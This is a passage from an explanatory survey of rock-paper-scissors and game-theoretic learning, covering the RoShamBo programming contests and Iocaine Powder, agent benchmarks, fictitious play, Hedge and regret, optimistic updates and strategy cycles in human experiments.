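McCracken and Bowling had already found a way around the problem for players who can tolerate a small loss. Each round, their method adds to the number of points the player may risk: 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to about 7.5 points, the most the player can expect to lose in a match of that length. The player can also risk points it has won, so the allowance lets it start taking risks before it has won any.

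This method was tested on 24 programs that predict their opponents. The worst program's total over its 24 matches rose from −19,674 points to 101, while the best program's total barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. Fifteen programs improved significantly and none got significantly worse, so the protection had almost no downside in this group, though it can't turn a poor predictor into a top program.

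In poker, the player may also have to risk losses to learn how the opponent plays. When an opponent folds, their cards stay hidden, so watching more hands may never show whether they are folding weak cards or strong ones. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) calculates how often a player can steer hands towards a showdown, where both players reveal their cards, without breaking a limit on worst-case losses. A looser limit can allow more of these observations, but with diminishing returns. The limit holds even if the opponent adapts, but the conclusions about how the opponent plays assume that their strategy doesn't change.

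### Where the protection ends

An equilibrium player can publish the odds but has to keep each draw secret. If a program's random numbers come from a seed that the opponent can work out, the opponent can win every throw. People can be predictable too, because they find it hard to be random. *Behavioural Isomorphism, Cognitive Economy and Recursive Thought in Non-Transitive Game Strategy* (Dyson, 2019) reviews studies in which people throw rock slightly too often and let the previous result influence their next throw. Other studies, however, found roughly the right mix among professional athletes, and even among monkeys and pigeons.

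The player also has to know every move that the opponent can make. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors because both fall in, but loses to paper, which covers it. A player who doesn't know about the well and plays the usual three moves with equal probability loses an average of 1/3 of a point per throw to someone who always plays it. In the equilibrium of the four-move game, each player plays paper, scissors and the well a third of the time each, and never rock. The minimax theorem applies to both games, but this player used the equilibrium strategy for the three-move game while playing the four-move one. In a conflict without written rules, it may be hard for a player to know whether they have made this mistake.

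Large games raise a similar difficulty even when everyone knows the rules. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to solve directly. As Jeary and Turrini explain, programs such as Libratus, which beat top professionals, group similar hands and similar bet sizes together, solve the smaller game and translate the solution back to the full game. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, and some opponent could beat it.

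Methods for safe exploitation then need a different standard of safety. Jeary and Turrini measure safety relative to the worst case of the player's original approximate strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent does not make the player more exploitable than before. Davis (2015) points out that exploitability does not reflect how likely anyone is to play the worst-case counter, and that it can correlate poorly with results against actual opponents. An approximate equilibrium may therefore win for years before somebody finds a policy that beats it.

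With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium may give no protection. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. If all three flip coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players start choosing heads every time, the third, still flipping a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round. An adaptive player would notice the pattern, choose heads as well and lose nothing. But if the other two secretly used a single coin flip each round to make the same choice, even an adaptive player would lose an average of 1 point per round, whatever they did. Jeary and Turrini note that it remains an open question which strategy to call optimal in such games, even very small ones.

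The guarantee can also fail between two players whose interests partly overlap. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. If they follow different conventions, they crash, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Each driver can still work out the best result to guarantee alone, but it may be much worse than what they could get by coordinating. Announcing a policy can therefore help a driver, whereas in a zero-sum game it can at best do an equilibrium player no harm.

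## What did rock-paper-scissors programming contests show about opponent modelling?

A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random breaks even with everybody, including opponents who would be easy to beat. In a tournament that counts points and admits some weak players, a random player will finish behind anyone who can work out how the weak ones play. Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, ran two such programming contests in 1999 and 2000. Most of the entries adapted during a match, which makes the contests a good place to look for cycles among adaptive players.

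### The contests of 1999 and 2000

Each match had 1,000 throws. A program could use the full record of both sides' earlier throws, but it didn't know which program it was facing and kept no memory from one match to the next.

Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, warned entrants that the field would include weak programs (RoShamBo is another name for rock-paper-scissors). One took its throws from the digits of pi. Another, Switchalot, repeated its last throw 12% of the time and otherwise chose between the other two at random. After throwing scissors, it threw rock 44% of the time, paper 44% and scissors 12%. An opponent who responded with paper would beat rock, tie with paper and lose to scissors, gaining an average of 0.32 points per throw.

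Billings refused entries that only threw at random, explaining that such a program was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". A random program could finish lower against stronger programs, as it did in McCracken and Bowling's tournaments, where all the other programs predicted their opponents' moves.

Billings (2000) later wrote that modelling opponents would probably be essential for world-class play in both poker and rock-paper-scissors. It proved unnecessary in two-player poker, where Libratus beat top professionals with an approximate equilibrium. The games differ because poker players who make mistakes can lose money to an equilibrium player, while every rock-paper-scissors strategy breaks even on average against one.

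The 1999 contest had two divisions. In one, every point counted, so the program that took the most points from weak opponents won. The other repeatedly eliminated the lowest finishers until only strong programs were left, and a program could win it by beating each of them narrowly.

Tim Dierks submitted a program that reconstructed the contest software's random number generator and won every throw against random play. Billings congratulated him but excluded the program from the official event.

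Before the contest, a reader, Randolph Jones, objected that it would be a "crap-shoot". He argued that any program that isn't random is predictable in principle, so the winner would be whoever happened to have the right counters to the other entries. Billings replied that there was a hierarchy of strong programs, and that the exact mix of entries would matter little.

The results mostly favoured Billings. According to an account quoted by Boing Boing (2002), a program called Iocaine Powder won all 25 of the open tournaments and finished first in each of six further sets of 25 among the best programs. These repetitions rule out luck in the throws, but not the possibility that Iocaine Powder happened to suit those particular opponents. The second contest is better evidence on that point because it had new entrants. ICGA's *Roshambo*, a page of the International Computer Games Association, lists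 Iocaine Powder third in that contest. The winner was Greenberg, which extended Iocaine Powder's method.

### How Iocaine Powder works

Dan Egnor named his program Iocaine Powder after the poison in *The Princess Bride*, in which two men try to outguess each other over poisoned wine. The program works in three stages, and Bozsolik's *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo* describes it in detail.

The first stage predicts the opponent's next throw. One predictor picks the opponent's most frequent throw so far. Another looks for an earlier point in the match where the latest few throws also occurred, and predicts whatever followed them. In an example from *Rock paper scissors algorithms* (Lu, 2011), the opponent has just thrown rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, rock. The previous time this sequence occurred, scissors came next, so the program predicts scissors. Iocaine Powder runs this search with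 six different lengths of history.

The second stage derives six candidate throws from each predictor. Suppose Ann runs the program against Bob, and a predictor predicts that Bob will throw rock. The simplest response is paper. But Bob may know how Ann makes her predictions, and throw scissors to beat her paper. In that case Ann should throw rock. If Bob has anticipated this too, he will throw paper, and Ann should throw scissors. One more step brings her back to paper, so there are only three different responses.

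The other three candidates come from running the same predictor on Ann's own throws, in case Bob is using it against her. Suppose it also says that Ann will throw rock:

| What Bob does | Bob's throw | Ann's response |
|---|---|---|
| Follows his usual pattern | Rock | Paper |
| Anticipates that paper | Scissors | Rock |
| Anticipates that rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Predicts that Ann will throw rock | Paper | Scissors |
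| Anticipates that scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Anticipates that paper | Scissors | Rock |

This is close to level-k reasoning, in which each player responds to an opponent who thinks one step less. But the six candidates always include each throw twice, so they give Ann no reason to prefer any of them, and her results depend on how she chooses.

In the third stage, the program scores each candidate by how it would have done on the earlier throws, then plays the one with the highest score. Suppose Bob always plays whatever beats Ann's most frequent throw. The fourth candidate in the table, which uses the frequency predictor, then predicts his throw almost every time and soon has the highest score. Ann doesn't need to know in advance how many steps Bob thinks ahead, as long as that number stays the same.

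But Bob might change his method, so the program also compares records over different periods, such as the last 1,000, 100 or 10 throws, and uses whichever period has worked best. One of its predictors guesses at random. If every other candidate has been losing, random guessing has the best record, so the program uses it, which protects it against stronger opponents.

The extra candidates can help even against an opponent that doesn't reason. One of the weak programs in the contest played De Bruijn sequences, which contain every possible run of a given length exactly once. Suppose the length is four, and the last three throws have occurred once before in the sequence, followed by rock. Rock can't follow this time, because that would repeat a run of four. A simple pattern-matcher still predicts rock and plays paper, which ties with paper and loses to scissors. Iocaine Powder's third candidate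 is scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors, so it can't lose here. The program can learn this from the scores, without a rule about De Bruijn sequences.

Iocaine Powder does nothing to disguise its play, and Bozsolik expects that a program built to beat it would succeed. Anyone with the source code could run a copy during the match and predict its next throw, except when it chooses at random. The Hedge algorithm avoids this weakness by using past results only to set the odds of each move.

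Even a deterministic program may be hard to beat for an opponent who doesn't have its code. Perry Friedman, another participant in the 1999 discussion, had put such a program online, with only its first throw chosen at random. Only 16 of the 43 people who played it for 500 throws had a positive score, even on their best attempt. One player won 43 of the first 100 throws and lost 23, but after 312 throws had 105 wins and 105 losses. Friedman said he could beat the program because he knew its strategy.

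Andrzej Nagorko built Greenberg by adding more predictors and better history matching to Iocaine Powder. The improvement came from better predictions rather than more steps of second-guessing. *Iocaine Powder* (2019), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes a possible explanation from a comment in the source code of Phasenbott, the 1999 runner-up. Further steps stop being worthwhile after the first few, and if none of the basic predictions fits the opponent, the program's play becomes "effectively random".

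### Frequency-weighted random play

The hobbyist's essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes a more cautious adaptive player called Henny. Before each throw, Henny picks one of the opponent's earlier throws at random and plays whatever beats it. If the opponent has thrown rock 30 times, paper 45 times and scissors 25 times, Henny plays paper with probability 30%, scissors with 45% and rock with 25%.

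Suppose the opponent keeps throwing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Once the history reflects these odds, Henny's average gain per throw is

*r*² + *p*² + *s*² − *rp* − *ps* − *sr* = ½[(*r* − *p*)² + (*p* − *s*)² + (*s* − *r*)²].

The right side is never negative, and it is zero only when the opponent uses all three throws equally. In the example it is 0.0325, or about 33 points in 1,000 throws. That is enough to win roughly nine matches out of ten, because luck typically moves the score by only about 26 points. But always throwing scissors would gain 150 points against the same opponent, so Henny gets less than a quarter of the available points. Henny also ignores the order of throws. It responds to an opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors for the whole match as if the throws were random, although a pattern-matcher would soon win every throw.

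The essay calls Henny "essentially unexploitable in the limit". This is right for opponents who play each move with fixed odds, but an opponent who knows how Henny works can exploit it. That opponent can throw paper until Henny favours scissors, then switch to rock. After a long run of rock, Henny favours paper, so the opponent switches to scissors, and later back to paper.

If each run is 40% as long as the whole match up to that point, the opponent gains about 0.22 points per throw at the start of a run. That gain shrinks as Henny catches up, and by the end of the run the opponent loses about 0.13 points per throw. Over the whole run, the opponent gains an average of about 0.026 points per throw, or 26 points in 1,000 throws. Because the runs keep getting longer, Henny never catches up for good.

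Entrants in 1999 argued about tactics of this kind. Lee Daniel Crocker had written a program that played predictably for several throws and then switched to beat the expected counter. Jason Hutchens, whose program MegaHAL came third, believed that baiting a good opponent would always lose more points than it later gained. David desJardins replied that for any opponent who isn't random, there is a strategy that gains more than it loses. Henny shows that desJardins was right in principle. But that strategy is much harder to find when the opponent's method is secret and the match lasts only 1,000 throws.

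### Forty-three programs in one table

Most of the 43 programs that Lanctot and colleagues collected come from the first contest, while Greenberg comes from the second. The researchers measured how many points each program won per match on average against the whole pool, and how much it lost to the opponent in the pool that did best against it:

| Program | Average gain per match | Worst average loss per match |
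|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Shofar | 152.01 | 16.87 |

Any cycle through Greenberg must include a program that beats it. Greenberg's largest loss to any program in the pool was 3.65 points in 1,000 throws, averaged over 1,000 matches. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that loss, so Greenberg probably isn't at the top of a strict ranking. But an advantage that small would decide few matches. If luck affects the score about as much as in random play, the better program would win about 56% of matches.

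Phasenbott won almost as many points as Iocaine Powder on average, but lost to one opponent by 112 points per match. That margin is more than four times the typical effect of luck, so Phasenbott would lose nearly every match against that opponent. An adaptive program can therefore have strong average results and still have a serious weakness, although no other program in the pool could beat either of the two best programs by much.

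Another test is whether a top program dominates its rivals, meaning that it scores more than they do against every opponent. Greenberg dominated only five of the other 42 programs, and Iocaine Powder only one. This is consistent with their lead, because dominance is a very demanding standard. Flatbot3, a weak program in the pool, tries to use each throw equally often, and Antiflatbot does nothing but exploit it. A general predictor can have a far better record than Antiflatbot and still fail to dominate it, because the predictor needs some throws to detect Flatbot3's pattern. Specialists like Antiflatbot make dominance rare without necessarily creating any cycles.

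Lanctot and colleagues measured how predictable the programs were by training a neural network for each one to guess its next throw from the last 20 rounds. For the contest entries, the networks were right between 48% and 94% of the time, compared with 33% for random play. Part of this predictability is harmless. A good program will throw paper every time against "always rock", which a network can easily predict but "always rock" can't exploit.

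In another experiment, a network learned from matches among 30 of the programs and then predicted the throws of the other 13 as they played one another. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 69% for the programs it had trained on. Different programmers had evidently come up with similar ideas, and an adaptive player can learn about those ideas before it meets a particular opponent.

The worst losses in the table also depend on which opponents were in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs against each of the 43 to see whether they could do better than those opponents. The best attacker won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already in the pool. But the attackers used at most the last ten rounds, so they couldn't reproduce everything a program like Greenberg did. An opponent that ran a copy of such a program's code might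 win far more.

The same research tested whether learning agents could match the old contest programs. An agent that learned by playing against the pool averaged 258 points per match, slightly more than Iocaine Powder but less than Greenberg, and its worst loss was 11 points. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, averaged 201 points, with a worst loss of 46. These results are from 2023 and don't show how well current models play. Agents that practised only against copies of themselves learned much less about exploiting others. The best of the Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each throw from experience, broke even on average and had a worst loss of only 9 points.

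### Later contests and faster switching

Iocaine Powder's method remained competitive in later contests. Bau (2007) opened an online arena that penalised ties, which put purely random players at a disadvantage, and told entrants that very few programs could dominate Iocaine Powder. Another public site, rpscontest.com, had 2,968 programs by June 2019, according to a commenter in the MetaFilter discussion. Lu, whose programs ranked near the top of a similar contest, reported that the strongest programs won more than 80% of their matches and described how they had extended Iocaine Powder's method.

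Much of the development concerned how quickly a program should adjust when its opponent switches strategies. A program that adds up each candidate's results over the whole match adjusts slowly. One alternative is to multiply every score by about 0.9 after each throw, so that a result loses half its influence in less than seven throws. A more extreme method resets a candidate's score to zero as soon as it loses once. This adjusts very quickly to a real change, but an opponent can exploit it by throwing at random every tenth time, because a single chance loss erases the score of a candidate that was predicting correctly.

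The player that adapts fastest doesn't always win. Different selection methods suit different opponents, so some programs add a layer that scores the methods and picks the one that has worked best. As with simpler programs, someone who knew the top layer's rule could still look for a way to counter it.

Some improvement also happened between matches. According to the hobbyist's essay, many programs' code was available online, so authors could tune a new program against existing ones before entering it. An old program then faced opponents already tuned to beat it, while its own adaptation restarted with each match.

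High win rates in these contests are weak evidence about cycles. A program that wins 80% of its matches may lose the rest to bad luck, or to a few opponents that reliably beat it. That win rate can also come from a small advantage, an average gain of about 22 points in a match of 1,000 throws. Finding cycles requires knowing which programs beat which others, and by how much.

### Cycles among programs that learn

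*Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark at Waseda University with 54 agents, made up of three versions each of 18 methods. Most of the methods learned during a match, in ways that ranged from counting the opponent's throws to updating a neural network after every throw. Each match had 500 throws, and the researchers repeated the whole tournament ten times with different random seeds.

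They looked for cycles in a separate tournament of 19 agents. After combining two copies of the same method, they had 18 methods and found 177 three-cycles among the 816 possible groups of three. That is only slightly fewer than the average of about 204 expected if coin flips decided every result.

But this count treats any average score above zero as a win. Over ten matches of 500 throws, luck typically moves the average score between two equal players by about 6 points. A cycle is only as convincing as its narrowest win, which ranged from 15.9 to 37.3 points in the ten strongest cycles and was 15.9 points or less in the other 167. Many of those 167 may be due to chance, especially since the researchers compared so many pairs.

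The strongest cycle looks real, and all three of its members adapt:

- The first keeps a running count of all the opponent's throws and plays whatever beats the most likely one.
- The second also counts throws, but partly resets its estimates when the opponent seems to have changed.
- The third estimates what the opponent tends to throw after each of the three throws, and responds to that.

The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, all by at least 37 points in 500 throws. If luck has its usual effect, each should win about 98% of its matches against the one it beats. This shows that cycles can persist even when players learn from their opponents during a match. These learners are simple, though. Each has only one way of predicting and can't detect when its opponent has found a counter. Iocaine Powder could try several responses to each of them and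 keep the one that worked.

Better programs also had weaknesses. A neural network called LSTM_v1 came fourth among the 18 methods in the smaller tournament, while a support vector machine, a standard statistical method for classifying data, came 15th. The network appears in two of the ten strongest cycles, and the support vector machine beats it in both. The narrowest win in each cycle is 18.2 points, which suggests that this was the support vector machine's margin over the network, the only result the two cycles share. A program with a lead of that size would win about 84% of matches.

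The network lost to the support vector machine even though it updated after every throw and the support vector machine updated only after every 50. The losing margin was small compared with the other margins in those cycles. In one cycle, the network beat a third program by an average of 126 points, and that program beat the support vector machine.

The two highest scorers in the smaller tournament, A3C_v2 and RNN_v2, don't appear in any of the ten strongest cycles. Any other cycle they may belong to includes a win of at most 15.9 points in 500 throws, or about 3 points per 100. Greenberg's worst loss in the older pool was about 0.4 points per 100 throws. In both pools, then, any cycle that included the strongest programs had at least one narrow win, while some programs just below them lost clearly to particular opponents.

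The Waseda results also show that Billings's claim that the exact field matters little was roughly right for the best program but wrong for many of those below it. When Deng and colleagues ranked the 18 methods in both tournaments, the rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. One version of A3C_v1 came tenth of 54 in the full tournament, but the method came last when the researchers ran nine stronger agents without the easiest opponents. RNN_v2 came first in both of these tournaments and second in the one with 19 agents.

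Rankings can change without cycles. A program that wins heavily against weak opponents loses that advantage when they leave, even if no head-to-head results change. A correlation of 0.65 shows that scores depend on the field, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from cycles.

Training before a match also helped some adaptive players. In a smaller test with eight agents, a version of RNN_v2 that had learned from an earlier tournament scored 1,571 points, compared with 372 for a version that started untrained. Both kept learning during their matches.

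Deng and colleagues used the payoff table to model a population whose members sometimes switch methods, usually to one that does well against the method in use. Random play came seventh by points but had the largest share in this model, at 11.2%, where an equal share would be 5.6%. It only breaks even on average against any opponent, but no method can gain an advantage over it by learning how it plays.

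## Does learning from an opponent damp strategy cycles or drive them?

Two rock-paper-scissors players who each throw whatever beats the other's last throw can chase each other for ever. If Ann opens with rock and Bob with paper, they repeat the same six rounds until the match ends:

| Round | Ann | Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Bob |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Ann |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Bob |
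| 4 | Paper | Rock | Ann |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Bob |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | Ann |
| 7 | Rock | Paper | Bob |

Adaptation causes this cycle. If neither player ever changed, Bob's paper would beat Ann's rock every time. If only Ann adapted, she would switch to scissors in round 2 and keep winning. But when both adapt, the loser of each round switches and wins the next.

Every six rounds, each player throws rock, paper and scissors twice each, in a repeating order. Those are the equilibrium proportions, but anyone who noticed the order could beat either player every time. Much more careful learning rules can also produce average play close to equilibrium while the individual moves remain predictable.

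### Fictitious play

Responding to a single throw is an extreme way to learn. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player assumes that the opponent will keep throwing in the same proportions as over all rounds so far, and plays the best response to those proportions.

Suppose both players open with rock and settle ties between equally good throws in the order rock, paper, scissors. Their records are always identical, so they always make the same throw:

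| Rounds | Both throw | Total rock, paper, scissors so far | What each throw would have earned against that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 2, 3, −5 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | −7, 3, 4 |

Each run is two throws longer than the last, because the players need more and more evidence to outweigh the old record. But the runs take up a shrinking share of the match. After 100 rounds, the totals are 40, 27 and 33, and a player who threw at random in those proportions would have an exploitability of 0.07 points per throw. After 10,000 rounds, that figure is below 0.007. The actual play is still very predictable. A spectator who predicted that each throw would repeat the previous one would be right 9,900 times and wrong 99 times.

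Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but they may not settle on one equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes games with many equilibria in which a player's average keeps drifting.

The averages can also take a very long time to get close to equilibrium. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the two players' combined exploitability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, so halving it would take no more than about four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten moves per player in which halving it takes eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed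 that this factor can be arbitrarily large. In their game with 76 moves per player, it is about 256.

In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022), each player predicts how the opponent would respond to the player's own record, adds that response to the opponent's record and then chooses a throw. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of the average then shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/√*t*. The throws still cycle, and the average improves faster because the players go round the cycle faster. With the opening and tie rule above, both players soon repeat paper, scissors, rock for ever.

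### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem requires the players' interests to be strictly opposed. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Lloyd Shapley with publishing, in 1964, the first example of a game where fictitious play fails to converge. One version is rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth one point and a loss or a tie is worth nothing. Ann and Bob still compete for the point, but they now share an interest in avoiding ties.

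In this game, a fictitious player throws whatever beats the opponent's most frequent throw. If Ann opens with rock and Bob with paper, and each keeps their current throw when it ties for best, they go through the same six pairs of throws as in the first table. But they stay on each successive pair for longer: 1 round, then 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44. Eventually, each stretch lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before and makes up nearly a third of the match so far by the time it ends, so the averages swing back and forth for ever.

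This cycle is good for both players. They never tie, so together they earn one point every round. At equilibrium they would tie a third of the time and together earn only two thirds of a point per round on average. The mix of conflict and common interest matters because, as Moon notes, fictitious play also converges when the players' interests are identical.

### What a regret guarantee promises

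An opponent who knows that Bob uses fictitious play can work out his next throw from the record and win almost every round. Regret-minimising rules prevent this by randomising. One is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, the algorithm from the proof of the minimax theorem.

Hedge's guarantee holds against any opponent, including one who knows the algorithm and changes tactics every round. In rock-paper-scissors, its expected regret, or shortfall against the best single throw in hindsight, is at most about 94 points over 1,000 throws and 937 over 100,000. Playing that best throw every round would always have at least broken even, so Hedge's expected loss per throw is at most about 0.094 points over 1,000 throws and 0.0094 over 100,000.

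However, regret only compares a player with someone who made the same move every time. If Bob cycles through rock, paper, scissors in order for the whole match, playing the same move every time would only break even. Ann can therefore break even and have no regret, while a player who spotted the pattern would win every round.

When both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies must be close to equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most 0.01. Ann's average payoff is then within 0.01 of the most she could have earned against Bob's average strategy, and the same holds for Bob. Because their payoffs sum to zero, the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most 0.02.

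The guarantee implies much less in other games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result that players can have no regret even if every move they play is worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does.

### Why play keeps circling

Low regret doesn't make play settle either. Suppose Ann and Bob both use Hedge with steps so small that their probabilities change smoothly. The logarithm of the ratio between Ann's probabilities of rock and paper then changes at a rate proportional to the difference between what the two throws earn. If play returns to its starting point, the total change is zero, so rock and paper must have earned the same on average over the loop, and so must scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, this is possible only if Bob averaged one third of each throw. The players can therefore circle the equilibrium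 for ever without reaching it, while their averages over each loop match it exactly.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that this happens for a family of smooth learning rules that choose the mix with the highest past payoff minus a penalty for extreme mixes, a technique called regularisation. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move, play returns arbitrarily close to almost any starting point, infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties. If the equilibria leave some moves out, the players gradually abandon those moves and circle among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

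The proof uses a quantity that stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. For Hedge, this quantity is the sum of the two players' distances from equilibrium. While Ann is winning, she shifts towards her winning throws, and her distance from equilibrium grows in proportion to her winnings. Bob's distance shrinks by the same amount as he abandons his losing throws. Because the total never changes, the players cannot both reach equilibrium unless they start there.

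The total grows when the steps are of ordinary size. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) explain in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that play under the standard version of Hedge then spirals outwards, until the players use some moves almost all the time and others hardly ever. Learning therefore widens this cycle, even as the averages improve.

The path can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting odds grow until the path becomes unpredictable. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated smooth learning in a version of rock-paper-scissors where one player won a small number of points from the other in a tie. When ties were worth nothing, play followed regular loops. When they were worth 0.25 points, three of the five starting points for which they published measurements led to chaos, and at 0.5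 points, four did. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that it was impossible to predict which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce.

### Updates that make play settle

A small change to Hedge can reverse the outward spiral. Let *x*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) be the probability of move *i* in round *t*, and *v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) its expected payoff against the opponent's odds in that round. Standard Hedge multiplies each probability by exp(*ηv*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*)), where *η* sets the size of the steps, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The optimistic version uses

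*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*i*) ∝ *x*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) exp(*η*[2*v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) − *v*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*i*)]).

The expression in square brackets is the latest payoff plus its change since the previous round. If paper's payoff has just risen, the player assumes it will rise by the same amount again. This compensates for the delay that makes the players overshoot.

The effect can be calculated in matching pennies, where Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins a point if they match and Bob wins one if they don't. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and both players start close to the equilibrium of 50% heads. If both use standard Hedge, their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per round and doubles in 139 rounds. If both use the optimistic version, it shrinks by about 0.5% per round and halves in 137. If only one player uses the optimistic version, the two effects almost cancel out, and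 the distance still grows but takes more than 13,000 rounds to double.

Orabona (2026) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that under optimistic Hedge, play itself converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game if the steps are small enough. Earlier proofs assumed that the game had only one equilibrium. Orabona traces the optimistic idea to a 1980 paper by Popov, who proved convergence for a related rule.

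Convergence can still take longer than any realistic match. Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that if the equilibrium uses some move with only a small probability *δ*, convergence time can grow exponentially with 1/*δ*. The rule multiplies probabilities to update them, so a player who has almost abandoned a move responds very slowly to evidence in its favour. In their simulations of 1,500 rounds, convergence was much slower when the equilibrium used one move 90% of the time than when it used both equally. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that no single number of rounds is enough for every game.

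Learning also settles in some games with more than two players. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) studied harmonic games, in which the players' interests conflict but their payoffs need not add up to a constant. At every outcome, the gains and losses players could get from changing their own moves cancel out when the moves are suitably weighted. Optimistic rules converge exponentially fast in these games under a mild extra condition. The standard rules move away from equilibrium, at least when the game consists of separate contests between pairs of players.

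Shapley's game is not harmonic. After a tie, a player who changes throws either gains a point or scores the same, so no losses cancel the gains. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect optimistic players to escape that cycle.

These results also assume that players see what every move would have earned on average against the opponent's current odds. Real opponents reveal only the move they made. Someone who sees Bob throw rock once can't tell whether he had a 40% or a 90% chance of doing so, and needs many rounds to estimate how his odds are changing.

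### Cycles in groups of people

People, who see only their opponents' actual throws, also cycle. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) recruited 360 students at Zhejiang University and divided them into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds. In every round, software paired the members at random, then showed each player both throws and their own payoff. A tie earned 1 point, a loss 0, and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The students received cash in proportion to their points.

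On average, the students threw rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium mix. But the groups tended to go round in one direction, from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. The average group went round between about five and nine times in 300 rounds, depending on the payoffs. This was statistically significant at every payoff level, although 11 of the 59 groups in the analysis had a net movement in the opposite direction. (The researchers left out one group because its members rarely changed throws.)

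At all five payoff levels, the cycling was slightly faster in the second half of the session than in the first, so it did not fade with experience. It also appeared when a win paid 2, where each pair's payoffs always add up to 2 and the players' interests are therefore strictly opposed. In theory, the equilibrium should be stable when a win pays more than 2, but larger prizes did not clearly reduce the cycling. With only five payoff levels and a lot of variation between groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

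Wang, Xu and Zhou explain the cycle by how players responded to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their throw. Losers tended to switch to the throw that would have beaten their last opponent, except when a win paid only 1.1. Ann and Bob do both in the first table, since a throw that has just won is still the best response to the one it beat. A model that used the observed frequencies of these responses closely predicted the cycle's average speed. A model in which players considered only their own last throw predicted almost no cycling.

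The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Wang, Xu and Zhou report that *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* found persistent cycles when players could change their choice at any moment and saw what the whole group was doing, but little or no cycling when everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds. *Human Social Cycling Spectrum* (Wang and Yao, 2021), however, found cycles in data from six experiments on a two-player zero-sum game with four moves, in which people's overall move frequencies were already known to be close to equilibrium.

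### Who profits while a cycle lasts

Two learners who follow the same rule gain little from each other in a zero-sum game. In the simulations by Sato and colleagues, each player's long-run average payoff was the same as at equilibrium, though payoffs swung more along the way. A player who can predict where the cycle will go next gains more. If Bob always beats Ann's last throw, she can follow her own rock with scissors, her scissors with paper and her paper with rock, and win every round after the first.

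Sato and colleagues argue that regular cycles are a sign of crude learning, because anyone with even a basic ability to extrapolate could exploit them. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners would either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, leaving no regular cycle to exploit. The results on optimistic rules support the first possibility for zero-sum games. The students' behavior is a reason for caution, since they were still cycling after 300 rounds. But their cycles were slow and noisy, and they usually faced a new opponent, so predicting the cycles may not have helped them much.

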